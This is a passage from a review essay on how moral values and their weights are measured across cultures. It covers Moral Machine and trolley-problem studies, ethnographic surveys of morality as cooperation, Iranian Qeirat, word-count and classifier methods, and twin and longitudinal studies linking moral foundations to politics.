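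### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

The largest judgement tasks estimate weights on features of a case such as a victim's age or the number of people who die, not on moral foundations. They are still useful here because they cover far more countries than the vignette studies, and because participants choose between options instead of rating them, so a habit of giving high ratings cannot affect the results.

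The best known is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma the car can stay on course or swerve, and different characters die in each case. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after collecting nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- whether the characters are humans or pets
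- how many there are
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally
- whether the car has to swerve to spare them

The website combined these factors at random, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without it. For example, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

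Awad's team then compared 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each and grouped them by preference into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mostly Latin America, plus France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had a similar, moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally.

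The preference for sparing the young was also weaker in more collectivist countries, which the researchers link to respect for older people. This seems to reflect a concern with authority, but people's choices in the dilemmas aren't enough to confirm it, because someone might spare an old man out of respect, sympathy or a belief that all lives count equally.

Critics have objected to both the sample and the task. Visitors chose to take part, and most of those who gave details about themselves were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Such a sample can hide large differences between social classes, like those found in Brazil and Philadelphia. The website also forced people to choose. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most wanted cars to ignore features such as sex, age and status. A forced choice can show which way someone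 leans, but it can also make a preference they would rather not act on look like a firm principle.

In 2018, Richard Kim and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on Moral Machine data. They treated each choice as a trade-off between weighted features, with each person's weights drawn from a distribution for their group. They found that a few choices were enough to usefully estimate a person's weights. The same approach should work for moral foundations if someone collects suitable cases in enough countries.

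### Trolley problems in 45 countries

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Many people accept diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, but fewer accept pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. In 2022, Bence Bago and a large international team studied two possible reasons for this difference, with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. One is personal force, since pushing the man may seem worse than flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. The other is intention, since his death may seem worse when it is the means of stopping the trolley than when it is only a side effect.

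Bago's team sorted the countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters and found that people in all three were less willing to accept a sacrifice that involved personal force. In the West, personal force also mattered more when the death was intended. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence for this combined effect depended on which participants the researchers excluded. A country's collectivism was not strongly linked to its verdicts. The results support universality only for the effect of personal force, although some press coverage described them as evidence that moral judgement is universal.

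In 2020, Awad and colleagues compared responses to three versions of the trolley problem from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people were most willing to divert the trolley onto another track and least willing to push a man in front of it. Their willingness fell in between for a version in which the side track loops back, so that the one person's body stops the trolley. But the proportion who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

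Countries can therefore rank several acts in the same order and still disagree about how much worse one is than another. This disagreement matters whenever considerations conflict. Two societies may both prefer to save more lives and to save the young, but if they differ in the strength of these preferences, one may save a child over two pensioners while the other does the reverse. We could not predict which society would make which choice from their shared ranking alone.

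### Whose interests count?

The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures how much moral concern people have for different kinds of being. It asks them to place 30 entities, from relatives to murderers to coral reefs, in four rings, with those they feel most obliged to protect in the middle. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* that compared the answers of university students in 41 cultural groups. The order was broadly similar across the groups, especially in countries culturally close to the United States, with family and friends near the top and violent criminals at the bottom.

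The groups disagreed about the middle of the order. Only 21 of the 41 placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. This split may reflect only small differences between groups, since a small difference is enough to reverse the order of two entities with nearly the same average position. The differences may be no larger than those at the top of the order, where family is so far ahead that it stays first regardless. Checking this would require the averages and spreads as well as the rankings.

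*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, looked at how individuals differ on the same question. It used 42 student samples, which may overlap with the 41 groups, and two sets of nationally representative surveys with a total of 640,178 respondents. At least a quarter of people valued nature more than human outgroups, and about 35% put humans first. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, national characteristics explained only 5–7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned. This figure leaves out differences between nations that the researchers did not measure, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

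Who commits an offence can matter as well as who suffers it. In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues asked 6,354 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Romania, Brazil, South Korea and China to judge physical and emotional harm. In general, people judged the same act more wrong when an outsider committed it than when a member of their own group did. The Moral Foundations Vignettes mostly avoid this by describing strangers. A model that codes only which foundation an act violates would predict the same rating for both offenders, so it would need an extra term for the offender's group.

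## Texts, ethnographies and local moral vocabularies

Questionnaires and judgement tasks only pick up concerns that researchers thought to ask about. Anthropologists' field reports, sermons and everyday conversations have the advantage that nobody produced them to test a theory of morality. Researchers still have to decide what to look for in them, and in the two largest surveys of field reports they looked for the seven domains in the theory of morality as cooperation rather than the moral foundations.

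### Seven solutions to problems of cooperation

Morality as cooperation starts from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that human life repeatedly presents non-zero-sum games, in which everyone can come out ahead, and that moral rules are solutions to them, some produced by evolution and others invented by people. If so, there should be as many kinds of morality as kinds of cooperation.

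Help for relatives comes from kin selection. A gene for helping can spread if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is what the relative gains, and *c* is what the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

Group loyalty solves coordination problems. Two hunters who can only catch a deer together both want to cooperate, but each has to know where and when the other will turn up. Neither gains by cheating, so a shared convention or a leader is enough to coordinate them.

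Reciprocity deals with situations in which people do gain by cheating. Suppose a farmer who helps a neighbour with the harvest loses 1 and the neighbour gains 3. If both help each other, each has a net gain of 2. But whatever the neighbour does, a farmer is better off by 1 if he stays at home, and if both stay at home, neither gains anything. Farmers who meet every year can avoid this outcome by helping only those who helped them.

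The other four domains are ways of settling conflicts. Suppose two evenly matched men want a fruit tree valued at 4, and the loser of a fight over it would suffer injuries valued at −10. Fighting would give each man an average result of (4 − 10) ÷ 2, or −3, so even walking away with nothing is better. They can avoid the fight by displaying their strength until one backs down, by sharing the fruit, or by leaving the tree to whoever had it first.

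| Domain | Problem | Behaviour the theory expects people to praise | Nearest foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping kin | Caring for children, avoiding incest | None (care in part) |
| Group | Coordination | Joining in, following local customs | Loyalty |
| Reciprocity | Free riding | Returning favours, taking revenge | Fairness in part |
| Bravery | Conflict: displaying strength | Courage, endurance | None |
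| Deference | Conflict: giving way | Obedience, humility | Authority |
| Fairness | Conflict: dividing | Compromise, equal shares | Fairness |
| Property | Conflict: prior possession | Not stealing or trespassing | None |

The two theories divide fairness differently. MFQ-2 separates equality from proportionality, but Curry and colleagues count both as ways of dividing a disputed resource and treat reciprocity as a separate domain. Questionnaire data give some support to the distinction between family and group, since loyalty in MFQ-1 split into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community.

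### The dispute over purity

Moral foundations theory also has two foundations, care and purity, that match no single type of cooperation. Curry and colleagues think care is too general a term, because people help a child, a friend and a stranger for different reasons. They also argue that purity has no clear link to cooperation. Haidt and Joseph themselves had called purity an "odd corner" of morality, because it is not about how people treat each other.

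Several scholars objected in comments published with the article. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere seem to care about what happens to corpses and have moral views on masturbation and bestiality. People may be outraged by a man who has sex with a pig, but hardly because they see him as a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave as further examples the Indian rule against killing cows and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both sides want.

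Curry and colleagues reply that people moralize disgust only where avoiding something solves a cooperative problem. A neglected corpse can infect the neighbours, so dealing with it is a duty, but avoiding rotten food is not. They suggest that Hindus may protect cows as members of the family, and that bestiality is shameful because it implies that a man cannot attract a mate. They treat harm similarly, arguing that hitting someone is wrong if it is an unprovoked attack but can be good as punishment or self-defence.

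The claim about disgust is testable, and reactions to harmless offences seem to count against it. Many of the Americans in Over and Greenberg's study gave the family that eats its dead dog the worst possible rating, although the meal deprives nobody of help, respect or property. A defender could answer that the dog was a member of the family, like the cow. But if explanations can be this flexible, almost any taboo could be explained as a rule of cooperation.

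The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticizes moral foundations theory for neglecting disgust. *The (moral) language of hate* defends research on purity because the concept helps predict real behaviour, but grants that purity may have several parts.

### Field reports from 60 societies and then 256

Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies), to test whether people everywhere approve of the seven kinds of behaviour. They studied a standard sample of 60 societies from six world regions, including the Maasai, the Hopi, Koreans and Highland Scots. The sample's designers had tried to avoid societies that share customs because of a common history. For each society, the designers also required at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and at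 least one trained ethnographer who had stayed for over a year and could use the language.

The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of .58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fairness it was only .14, because the third coder had counted praise for any kind of sharing, while the other two counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

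Of the 962 moral judgements in the final data, 961 favour the cooperative behaviour. The exception comes from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs on Chuuk favour respect for property.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 9,653 paragraphs on ethics from 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for the virtues and vices of each domain, such as "fealty" and "insubordinately" for deference, and calculated what percentage of each paragraph's words came from each list. They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to predict from these percentages whether a human coder would have found each domain in a paragraph. The table shows the results of both studies.

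| Domain | Approving paragraphs (60 societies) | Societies with the domain, by hand | Same societies, by computer | 196 other societies, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 214 | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 127 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (by computer, also generosity) | 101 | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 133 | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 17 | 15% | 58% | 43% |
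| Property | 218 | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The computer's figures are much less reliable than the coders'. Its predictions matched the human codes for about 80% of paragraphs, but any one domain is absent from most paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" would have done better. For family, which the coders marked in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs, such a program would have been right 94% of the time. The computer found 110 of the 138 but also marked 469 others, so only 19% of its positive answers were right.

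Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors are probably similar in both groups of societies, so the true prevalence of the domains is probably similar too. But the computer found every domain in a smaller share of the additional societies, by 7 to 19 percentage points. Either the domains are somewhat less common there or the archive has less material about them. Differences between world regions were small. On a rank-based measure, region accounted for from 0.4% of the variation among paragraphs for property to 5.5% for heroism. These figures can't be compared with between-nation shares, which describe variation among people.

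### Does any society think cooperation is bad?

The word lists cannot answer this question, because "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that the Pashtun of northern Pakistan encourage children to steal from other houses, as a sign of self-reliance. Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle.

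Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between domains. In their view, admiration for a daring thief, for instance, shows bravery outweighing property. The theory allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it interferes with a larger one. The result of 961 to 1 is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the theory could explain many more exceptions in the same way. The coding rules also favoured positive judgements, since a bare mention of "property rights" counted as one.

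The evidence on fairness comes from only nine societies. If these were a random sample, as many as 28% of all societies could disapprove of dividing disputed resources, and there would still be a 5% chance that none of the nine did. The evidence on property comes from 54 societies, which lowers the corresponding share of all societies from 28% to about 5%.

Neither study compares the two theories, because the researchers searched only for the seven domains. Curry and colleagues came across chastity, honesty, hospitality and some forms of purity in the same paragraphs but did not code them. If they had, they might have found purity to be as widespread as family loyalty.

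### Why a mention is not a weight

In these surveys, a society gets the same mark for family whether family is its highest duty or a minor one. Two societies can therefore have identical records and still disagree about what to do when two of their shared values conflict. The philosopher David Wong, another of the commentators, gives an example from a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both men recognized duties to family and to justice, but they weighted them differently.

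Conflicts of this kind would be the best ethnographic evidence of how people weigh values, since they work like a judgement task. But Curry and colleagues found only 18 besides the case from Chuuk, nine of them between family and group. They say they could not measure how strongly people held each value. Their impression was that societies differed on whether family came before the group, and that the duty of revenge sometimes outweighed group harmony and sometimes gave way to it.

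The number of mentions is not a substitute for a measure of moral weight, because it depends on what ethnographers wrote about. The coders tended to find more of the seven domains in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of .43). Some domains are also easier to find than others. There are many ways to help a relative, but the coders accepted only one narrow kind of fairness, which may be why they found fairness in so few societies.

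Ethnographies also tend to describe a people as if its members agreed. A sentence about what "the Maasai" admire does not show how much rich and poor Maasai differ, so researchers cannot use these records to measure how much moral weights vary within a society either.

### Qeirat and the limits of a fixed list

Searching for known moral concerns cannot reveal new ones, so Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) interviewed Iranians about their moral values. *Foundations of morality in Iran* reports six studies with a total of 1,945 participants. The research began with a Persian translation of MFQ-1, which did not work in the same way as in the United States, and then moved to the interviews. The interviewees raised concerns similar to the foundations, but also Qeirat, a value with no exact English equivalent. It covers guarding and protecting female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family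 and the country.

The researchers then wrote a 24-item scale to measure Qeirat. People who scored high on it also tended to score high on loyalty, authority and purity, to be more religious, and to do more to hold on to their partners. Atari and colleagues suggest that Qeirat supports close-knit kinship, which helps keep resources within the group. They conclude that Iran has a moral foundation beyond the original five.

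The correlations also fit other interpretations. Qeirat could be a virtue that Iranian culture has built from loyalty, authority and purity. Supporters of morality as cooperation call similar combinations "moral molecules", and analyse honour as reciprocity plus heroism and filial piety as family plus deference. Razavi, Shaban-Azad and Srivastava (2023), in *Gheirat as a Complex Emotional Reaction to Relational Boundary Violations*, treat qeirat as an emotional reaction to someone crossing the boundaries of a relationship. Interviews with adults cannot establish which interpretation is right, because the criteria for a foundation include signs of innate preparation.

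For measuring weights, whether Qeirat adds information matters more than whether it is a foundation. If two Iranians with the same foundation scores but different Qeirat scores reach different verdicts on a man who fails to defend his sister, a profile without Qeirat leaves out something important. Researchers could test this by checking whether adding a Qeirat score to a model that already includes the foundation scores improves its predictions of verdicts. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* describes a Persian version of the morality-as-cooperation questionnaire, so researchers could also check whether its family and bravery scores already capture Qeirat.

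The later MFQ-2 has no Qeirat scale, and its loyalty items leave out the family, so it would miss much of what the Iranian interviewees described. Adding a Qeirat scale everywhere might not help, because people without the concept could interpret its items differently. It may be better to compare nations on a common set of scales and add local scales to describe each one.

Other researchers have also started from the material instead of a preset list of moral categories. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* looks for such categories in traditional societies' lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment, because its authors doubt that existing theories cover all non-Western concerns. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, the most common dilemmas were about what people owe to those they have relationships with, and the type of dilemma varied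 widely with who else was involved. The researchers conclude that a handful of broad categories is sometimes too coarse.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest way to measure moral language is to count words from a list. The first Moral Foundations Dictionary had about 32 words for each foundation, and the second version has about 210, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*. The care words include "compassion" and "brutality", and the authority words include "duty" and "overthrowing". A 2,000-word sermon with ten care words has a care score of 0.5%.

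Anyone can check how a word list produced a score, but lists ignore context. Alfano and colleagues had to leave "own" out of their property list because it also occurs in phrases like "her own family". When they expanded their lists with a database of related words, it returned synonyms for "penis" in response to "member". Lists are also tied to a language. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary existed only in English, so Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues built a Japanese version (*Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, 2019).

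A second method represents each word as a series of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A program averages the vectors of the words in a text, does the same for the words on a foundation's list, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. A text about a cruel landlord can score high on care even if it contains none of the listed words.

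To train a classifier, people read thousands of texts and mark which moral foundations each one expresses, and a language model learns to predict their labels. More recently, researchers have also asked large language models to label texts without such training.

Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compare these approaches in *Less Is Moral* using AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with a certain label than to a random text without it. Guessing gives .50. Mformer, a set of classifiers trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news articles, reached .89 on other tweets from the same collection but only .70 on a collection of everyday moral rules. A system that prompts a language model without training it scored only .77 on the tweets but held almost steady at .76 on the rules. This system reached .96 on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are unusually easy because each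 describes a single, clear violation.

Fu and Rizoiu's own classifier also uses scores for the seven domains of morality as cooperation. Without them, its F1 score on the vignettes, which penalizes both missed and false labels, fell from .67 to .50. The domains evidently help to identify the foundations, which fits Fu and Rizoiu's view that the two theories are largely complementary.

Even a perfect classifier would only reproduce the judgements of the people who labelled the texts. Those people often disagree, and they may miss meanings that are obvious to the writer's own community. Most classifiers detect what a text is about, not how much its author cares about it, so a text that calls patriotism overrated may score as high on loyalty as one that praises it.

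### What sermons, speeches and small talk show

In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Nosek used the first dictionary to compare sermons by liberal and conservative American clergy. Liberal clergy used more words for care and fairness, and conservative clergy used more for authority and purity, much as one would expect from the questionnaires. But liberal clergy also used more loyalty words, contrary to the questionnaire results.

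The psychologist Jeremy Frimer later repeated and extended the analysis with far more texts. Only 30% of the tests replicated, and the effects were about 38 times smaller. An original difference of one standard deviation would shrink to less than 0.03 standard deviations, far too small to tell one group's texts from the other's. This shows that the original word counts were a poor guide to differences in the groups' values, not that the groups have the same values, since they differ clearly on questionnaires.

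Politicians' moral language varies with the topic and the situation. In Senate debates on abortion between 1989 and 2006, Republicans used more purity words than Democrats but also more fairness words. On Twitter in 2014, liberal members of Congress used more words than conservatives for every foundation except authority. PsyPost's *Members of Congress with less political power* describes a study in which politicians used most kinds of moral language more often in their speeches when their party was in the minority. This is probably because losing an election gives politicians more reason to appeal to morality, rather than because it makes them care more about it.

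Ordinary conversation contains less moral language than people think. When psychologists asked 581 Americans how much of their daily talk touched on morality, the average estimate was about 21.5%. They then analysed 50,961 snippets of speech from 542 other Americans, who had carried recorders that switched on at intervals. Trained students found moral content in only 4.7% of the snippets. A classifier detected it in 2.2% of 111,886 private Facebook posts. The gap between estimates and recordings is partly because a conversation can touch on morality even if most short snippets from it do not, but it seems too large for this to be the only reason.

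The most common foundation also varied with the medium. Care came first in the recordings, where purity was more common than fairness. On Facebook, fairness came first, with 47.5% of moral posts, and purity was rare. The two sources covered different people, and one group of recordings was made before and after a meditation course, which may have encouraged spiritual talk. Even so, a researcher who treated frequency as weight would reach opposite conclusions from the two sources about how Americans rank fairness and purity.

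Word frequency is a poor substitute for an endorsement score, a relative score or a judgement coefficient. People have little reason to mention a rule that everyone around them keeps, so a concern can be very important to them yet almost absent from their speech. They may also mention a value often because others are violating it, or because it persuades an audience. The same problem arises when researchers count value words in the reasons language models give for their verdicts.

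Word counts are more useful for comparing similar texts from roughly the same setting, such as one newspaper's editorials in different years. To measure moral weights with word counts, researchers would need to collect texts and moral judgments from the same people, in each language and setting, and show that people who use more purity words also condemn impure acts more strongly.

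## Twins, repeated surveys and politics: where the weights come from

In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported that American liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations about equally. Supporters of the theory think that people's weights are partly genetic and make some political views more appealing to them. Critics suspect that people often choose a political side first and then answer moral questions to match. Researchers have tested both ideas with twin studies and repeated surveys of the same people, nearly always using endorsement scores to measure weights.

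### How closely moral scores follow politics

The table compares two sets of correlations between endorsement scores and political position. A positive correlation means people further to the right score higher. The first set comes from Haidt's *Are moral foundations heritable?* and covers 28,596 people in a 2008 dataset, most of them American. The second comes from Castilla-Estévez's *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (2026), which pooled 46 studies of 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The last column shows the range in which about 95% of the true correlations in such samples should fall, calculated from the published variance between samples.

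| Foundation | Mostly American dataset | Outside the United States | Likely range outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −.29 | −.15 | −.41 to .12 |
| Fairness | −.43 | −.24 | −.51 to .06 |
| Loyalty | .43 | .28 | .00 to .52 |
| Authority | .55 | .39 | .08 to .63 |
| Purity | .54 | .36 | .06 to .61 |

Outside the United States, political position accounts for about 15% of the variation in authority scores (.39 squared) and 2% in care scores. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more right-wing of two random people in the same sample will have the higher authority score about 63% of the time, while the more left-wing will have the higher care score only about 55% of the time. In some samples, the link between left-wing politics and higher care scores probably disappears or reverses.

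The first column probably exaggerates the American pattern. In *Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues combined 89 samples totalling 226,674 people. They found that moral foundations correlated more strongly with politics among visitors to YourMorals, the survey website run by the theory's proponents, than in other samples. Visitors to the site tend to be interested in politics. Kivikangas reports in an article for SPSP that liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics resemble each other more, and that among Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest, liberals and conservatives did not differ on any foundation.

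The relationship between politics and moral foundations also depends on the labels a survey uses. Politics is more closely related to care when people place themselves between left and right, and more closely related to purity when they choose between liberal and conservative. Neither pair of labels means the same thing everywhere. In much of the former Soviet bloc, according to Castilla-Estévez, the main divide is between nationalist and socialist positions on one side and liberal, globalist ones on the other, so a voter there can be both left-wing and traditional. Castilla-Estévez also found that fairness and authority are more closely related to politics in countries with individualist values, and that purity is less closely related to it in countries with traditional values. Culture made no clear difference for care or loyalty.

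MFQ-1 asks mostly about equality, which correlates with left-wing politics, while proportionality in MFQ-2 correlates with right-wing politics, so the correlation for fairness does not show that conservatives care less about fairness in general. The choice of items may also affect results for the binding foundations. *Social Justice and Social Order* (Janoff-Bulman and Carnes, 2016) found that both liberals and conservatives endorse a morality focused on the group, but liberals emphasize social justice and conservatives social order. Only libertarians lacked a group-focused morality. A questionnaire with more items on what a society owes its members might therefore make liberals look less individualistic.

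### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together. If identical twins have more similar authority scores than fraternal twins, genes are a possible reason.

The standard model divides the variation in a score into three shares that add up to 1. *A* is the genetic share, also called heritability. *C* is the share due to surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' religion. *E* is everything that makes twins differ, including separate friends, separate experiences and errors of measurement. The model implies that:

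- the correlation between identical twins = *A* + *C*
- the correlation between fraternal twins = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*A*, so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. Suppose identical twins correlate at .50 on authority and fraternal twins at .30. Then *A* is .40, *C* is .10 and *E* is .50.

The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their morals, the model will attribute some of the effect of that treatment to genes. The opposite error occurs when parents resemble each other genetically. If both have a similar genetic leaning towards tradition, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant variants, and the model will attribute some of the resulting similarity to upbringing.

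Heritability also describes a particular population at a particular time. If every school in a country taught obedience the same way, schooling would no longer contribute to differences in authority scores, so the genetic share of those differences would rise even though nobody's genes had changed.

### Why twin studies disagree

Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and three colleagues published the first major twin test of the theory in 2017. They had surveyed Australian twins in about 2008 and again about two years later. They found little evidence that foundation scores were heritable, and the scores changed considerably between the two surveys.

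Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper and thought its measure of the foundations was too poor to support either conclusion. The first survey had only two items per foundation, while the measure of political ideology had 23. Haidt's team had dropped three of the ten moral items from its own questionnaire. In the 2008 dataset, the internal consistency of these two-item scales averaged .53, compared with .74 for the full MFQ-1 scales.

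Smith's team had defended the short scales by showing that they correlated at .73 to .88 with longer ones. Some correlation was inevitable, because the longer scales contained the same two items plus two more. When Haidt filled four columns with random digits and correlated the average of the first two with the average of all four, he got .74.

Poor measurement lowers estimates of both heritability and stability. Random error reduces the correlations between identical twins and between fraternal twins by the same proportion. If the true heritability of a foundation were 40%, a scale with a reliability of .74 would give an estimate of about 30%, and one with a reliability of .53 about 21%. With 300 pairs of each kind, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points, so researchers could easily fail to distinguish 21% from zero.

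The highest correlation to expect between scores on two surveys is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Haidt's reliability figures are .53 for the two-item scales and .71 for the four-item scales of the second survey, which puts the limit at about .61. The twins' scores would therefore have appeared to change a good deal even if their concerns had not changed at all.

Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, responded by reanalysing the answers in ways designed to inflate heritability. They ignored the division into five foundations and dropped items on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical ones. Heritability was still only 12–14% with the ten-item questionnaire and 23–24% with the 20-item one, and models without any genetic influence fitted just as well. These results count against a large genetic effect on the measured scores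 but do not rule out a moderate effect on the underlying concerns. The estimate was also higher for the longer questionnaire, as would be expected if Haidt's criticism were right.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) analyzed two twin datasets with 2,020 people in total and reached a very different result. They estimated heritability at 49% for the individualizing foundations and 66% for the binding foundations. They also needed a general factor for overall moral concern, which was 40% heritable.

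Much of the contrast comes from Zakharin and Bates's use of a common pathway model, which first estimates what several foundation scores have in common and then divides the variation in that common factor into genetic and environmental shares. Random errors in the loyalty items are unrelated to errors in the authority items, so they stay out of the factor and do not lower its heritability.

Suppose the binding factor has a heritability of 66% and a loyalty score has a loading of .7 on it. The factor then accounts for 49% of the variation in loyalty scores (.7²), and genes acting through the factor account for 32% (.49 × .66). If a shorter loyalty scale has a loading of only .5, the genetic share falls to 17%. Two researchers could therefore correctly report 66% and 17% for the same twins, if one is describing a shared concern and the other a score on a short questionnaire.

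The higher figure is better evidence of whether genes influence moral outlook, but it is weak evidence about loyalty in particular, because the factor contains whatever loyalty, authority and purity have in common. That could include religiosity or a conservative identity. The general factor is even harder to interpret, because a habit of choosing high ratings might also be partly genetic.

Evidence that each foundation has its own genetic influences is weaker. In their abstract, Zakharin and Bates report such influences for three foundations (care, fairness and purity), but in their discussion they write that three of the five were not significant, which leaves only two. They suggest that people may learn the difference between loyalty and authority, or that the short questionnaires in both datasets could not detect a genetic difference.

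A German study of 273 twin pairs, which also corrected for measurement error, found almost the reverse pattern. Genes accounted for 76% of the variation in care and 44% in fairness, but only 22% in purity and little or none in loyalty and authority. The twins' shared surroundings accounted for about a quarter to a third of the variation in each binding foundation. The samples are too small, and the questionnaires too different, to show which foundations are most heritable.

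Genetic influence is easier to find with other measures of morality. Smith and Hatemi found consistent evidence of heritability in twins' judgements of moral dilemmas. PsyPost describes a later study by Timothy Bates in which 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia answered a questionnaire on utilitarian thinking. Heritability was 58% for impartial commitment to everyone's welfare and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Neither study estimated judgement coefficients for the foundations, but their results make it less likely that moral outlook is an exception to the general rule that psychological traits are partly heritable.

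### Does politics come first?

If foundations shape politics, a person's foundation scores should predict later changes in their political views, and if politics shapes the scores, their political views should predict later changes in the scores. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested both predictions on three groups who had answered questions on morality and politics more than once. According to Penn State, these were over 1,000 people from the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

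The usual method is a cross-lagged model. With *F* for a foundation score, *P* for political position, and 1 and 2 for the two surveys, it consists of two equations:

- *F*₂ = *aF*₁ + *bP*₁ + error
- *P*₂ = *cP*₁ + *dF*₁ + error

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how stable each measure is. The cross-lagged coefficient *b* measures how well politics predicts the later foundation score among people who started with the same score, and *d* measures the reverse. In the 2019 study, political ideology predicted moral foundations two or three times better than foundations predicted ideology, and political attitudes were also more stable.

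Unequal reliability can produce such a result by itself. Suppose everyone's foundations and politics stay exactly the same and neither affects the other, but the two correlate at .5. If the foundation score has a reliability of .7 and the political measure .9, the model would give a *b* of .14 and a *d* of .05. Politics would appear to predict morality about three times as well as morality predicts politics, because the first foundation score measures a person's real concern imprecisely and their politics supplies some of the missing information.

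Hatemi and colleagues examined the criticism of their earlier measures and found no support for the claim that faulty measurement explained the results. They conclude only that political beliefs "might drive" moral evaluations, and Hatemi points out that one thing can predict another without causing it. Still, as the imaginary case shows, the ratio of the two coefficients is weak evidence unless the model corrects for error in both measures.

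Even perfect measures would leave two problems. First, a survey that follows adults for a year or two will miss the effect of a child's concern with authority if it has already drawn her towards conservative politics by the age of 20. Second, Haidt says political identity is "socially sticky", so someone may become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country and still vote for the same party. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since neither a change in politics nor the lack of one would count against it.

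The other problem is that a third factor may influence both moral values and politics. For example, a need for certainty could lead someone to value obedience and also to vote for conservatives. Comparing identical twins helps because genes and a shared upbringing cannot explain why one twin is further to the right than the other. Ahlskog and Oskarsson (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders Across Three Domains*, used Swedish identical twins to check how well moral values, psychological traits and social background predict political preferences. As a rough rule, half of the association in ordinary surveys came from factors the twins shared. In the remaining half, the influence could still run in either direction.

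Experiments offer more direct evidence that political loyalties affect the answers. When psychologists varied whom a moral act affected, both liberals and conservatives endorsed the foundations more strongly when the act affected their own side. Some questionnaire items are also close to political opinions, such as being proud of one's country's history. Haidt concedes that many items measure attitudes people have built on top of the foundations rather than the foundations themselves. So politics could change endorsement scores without changing the intuitions the theory is about. In that case, these findings would not count against the theory, but the questionnaire would be a worse test of it.

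### Innate foundations or learned rules

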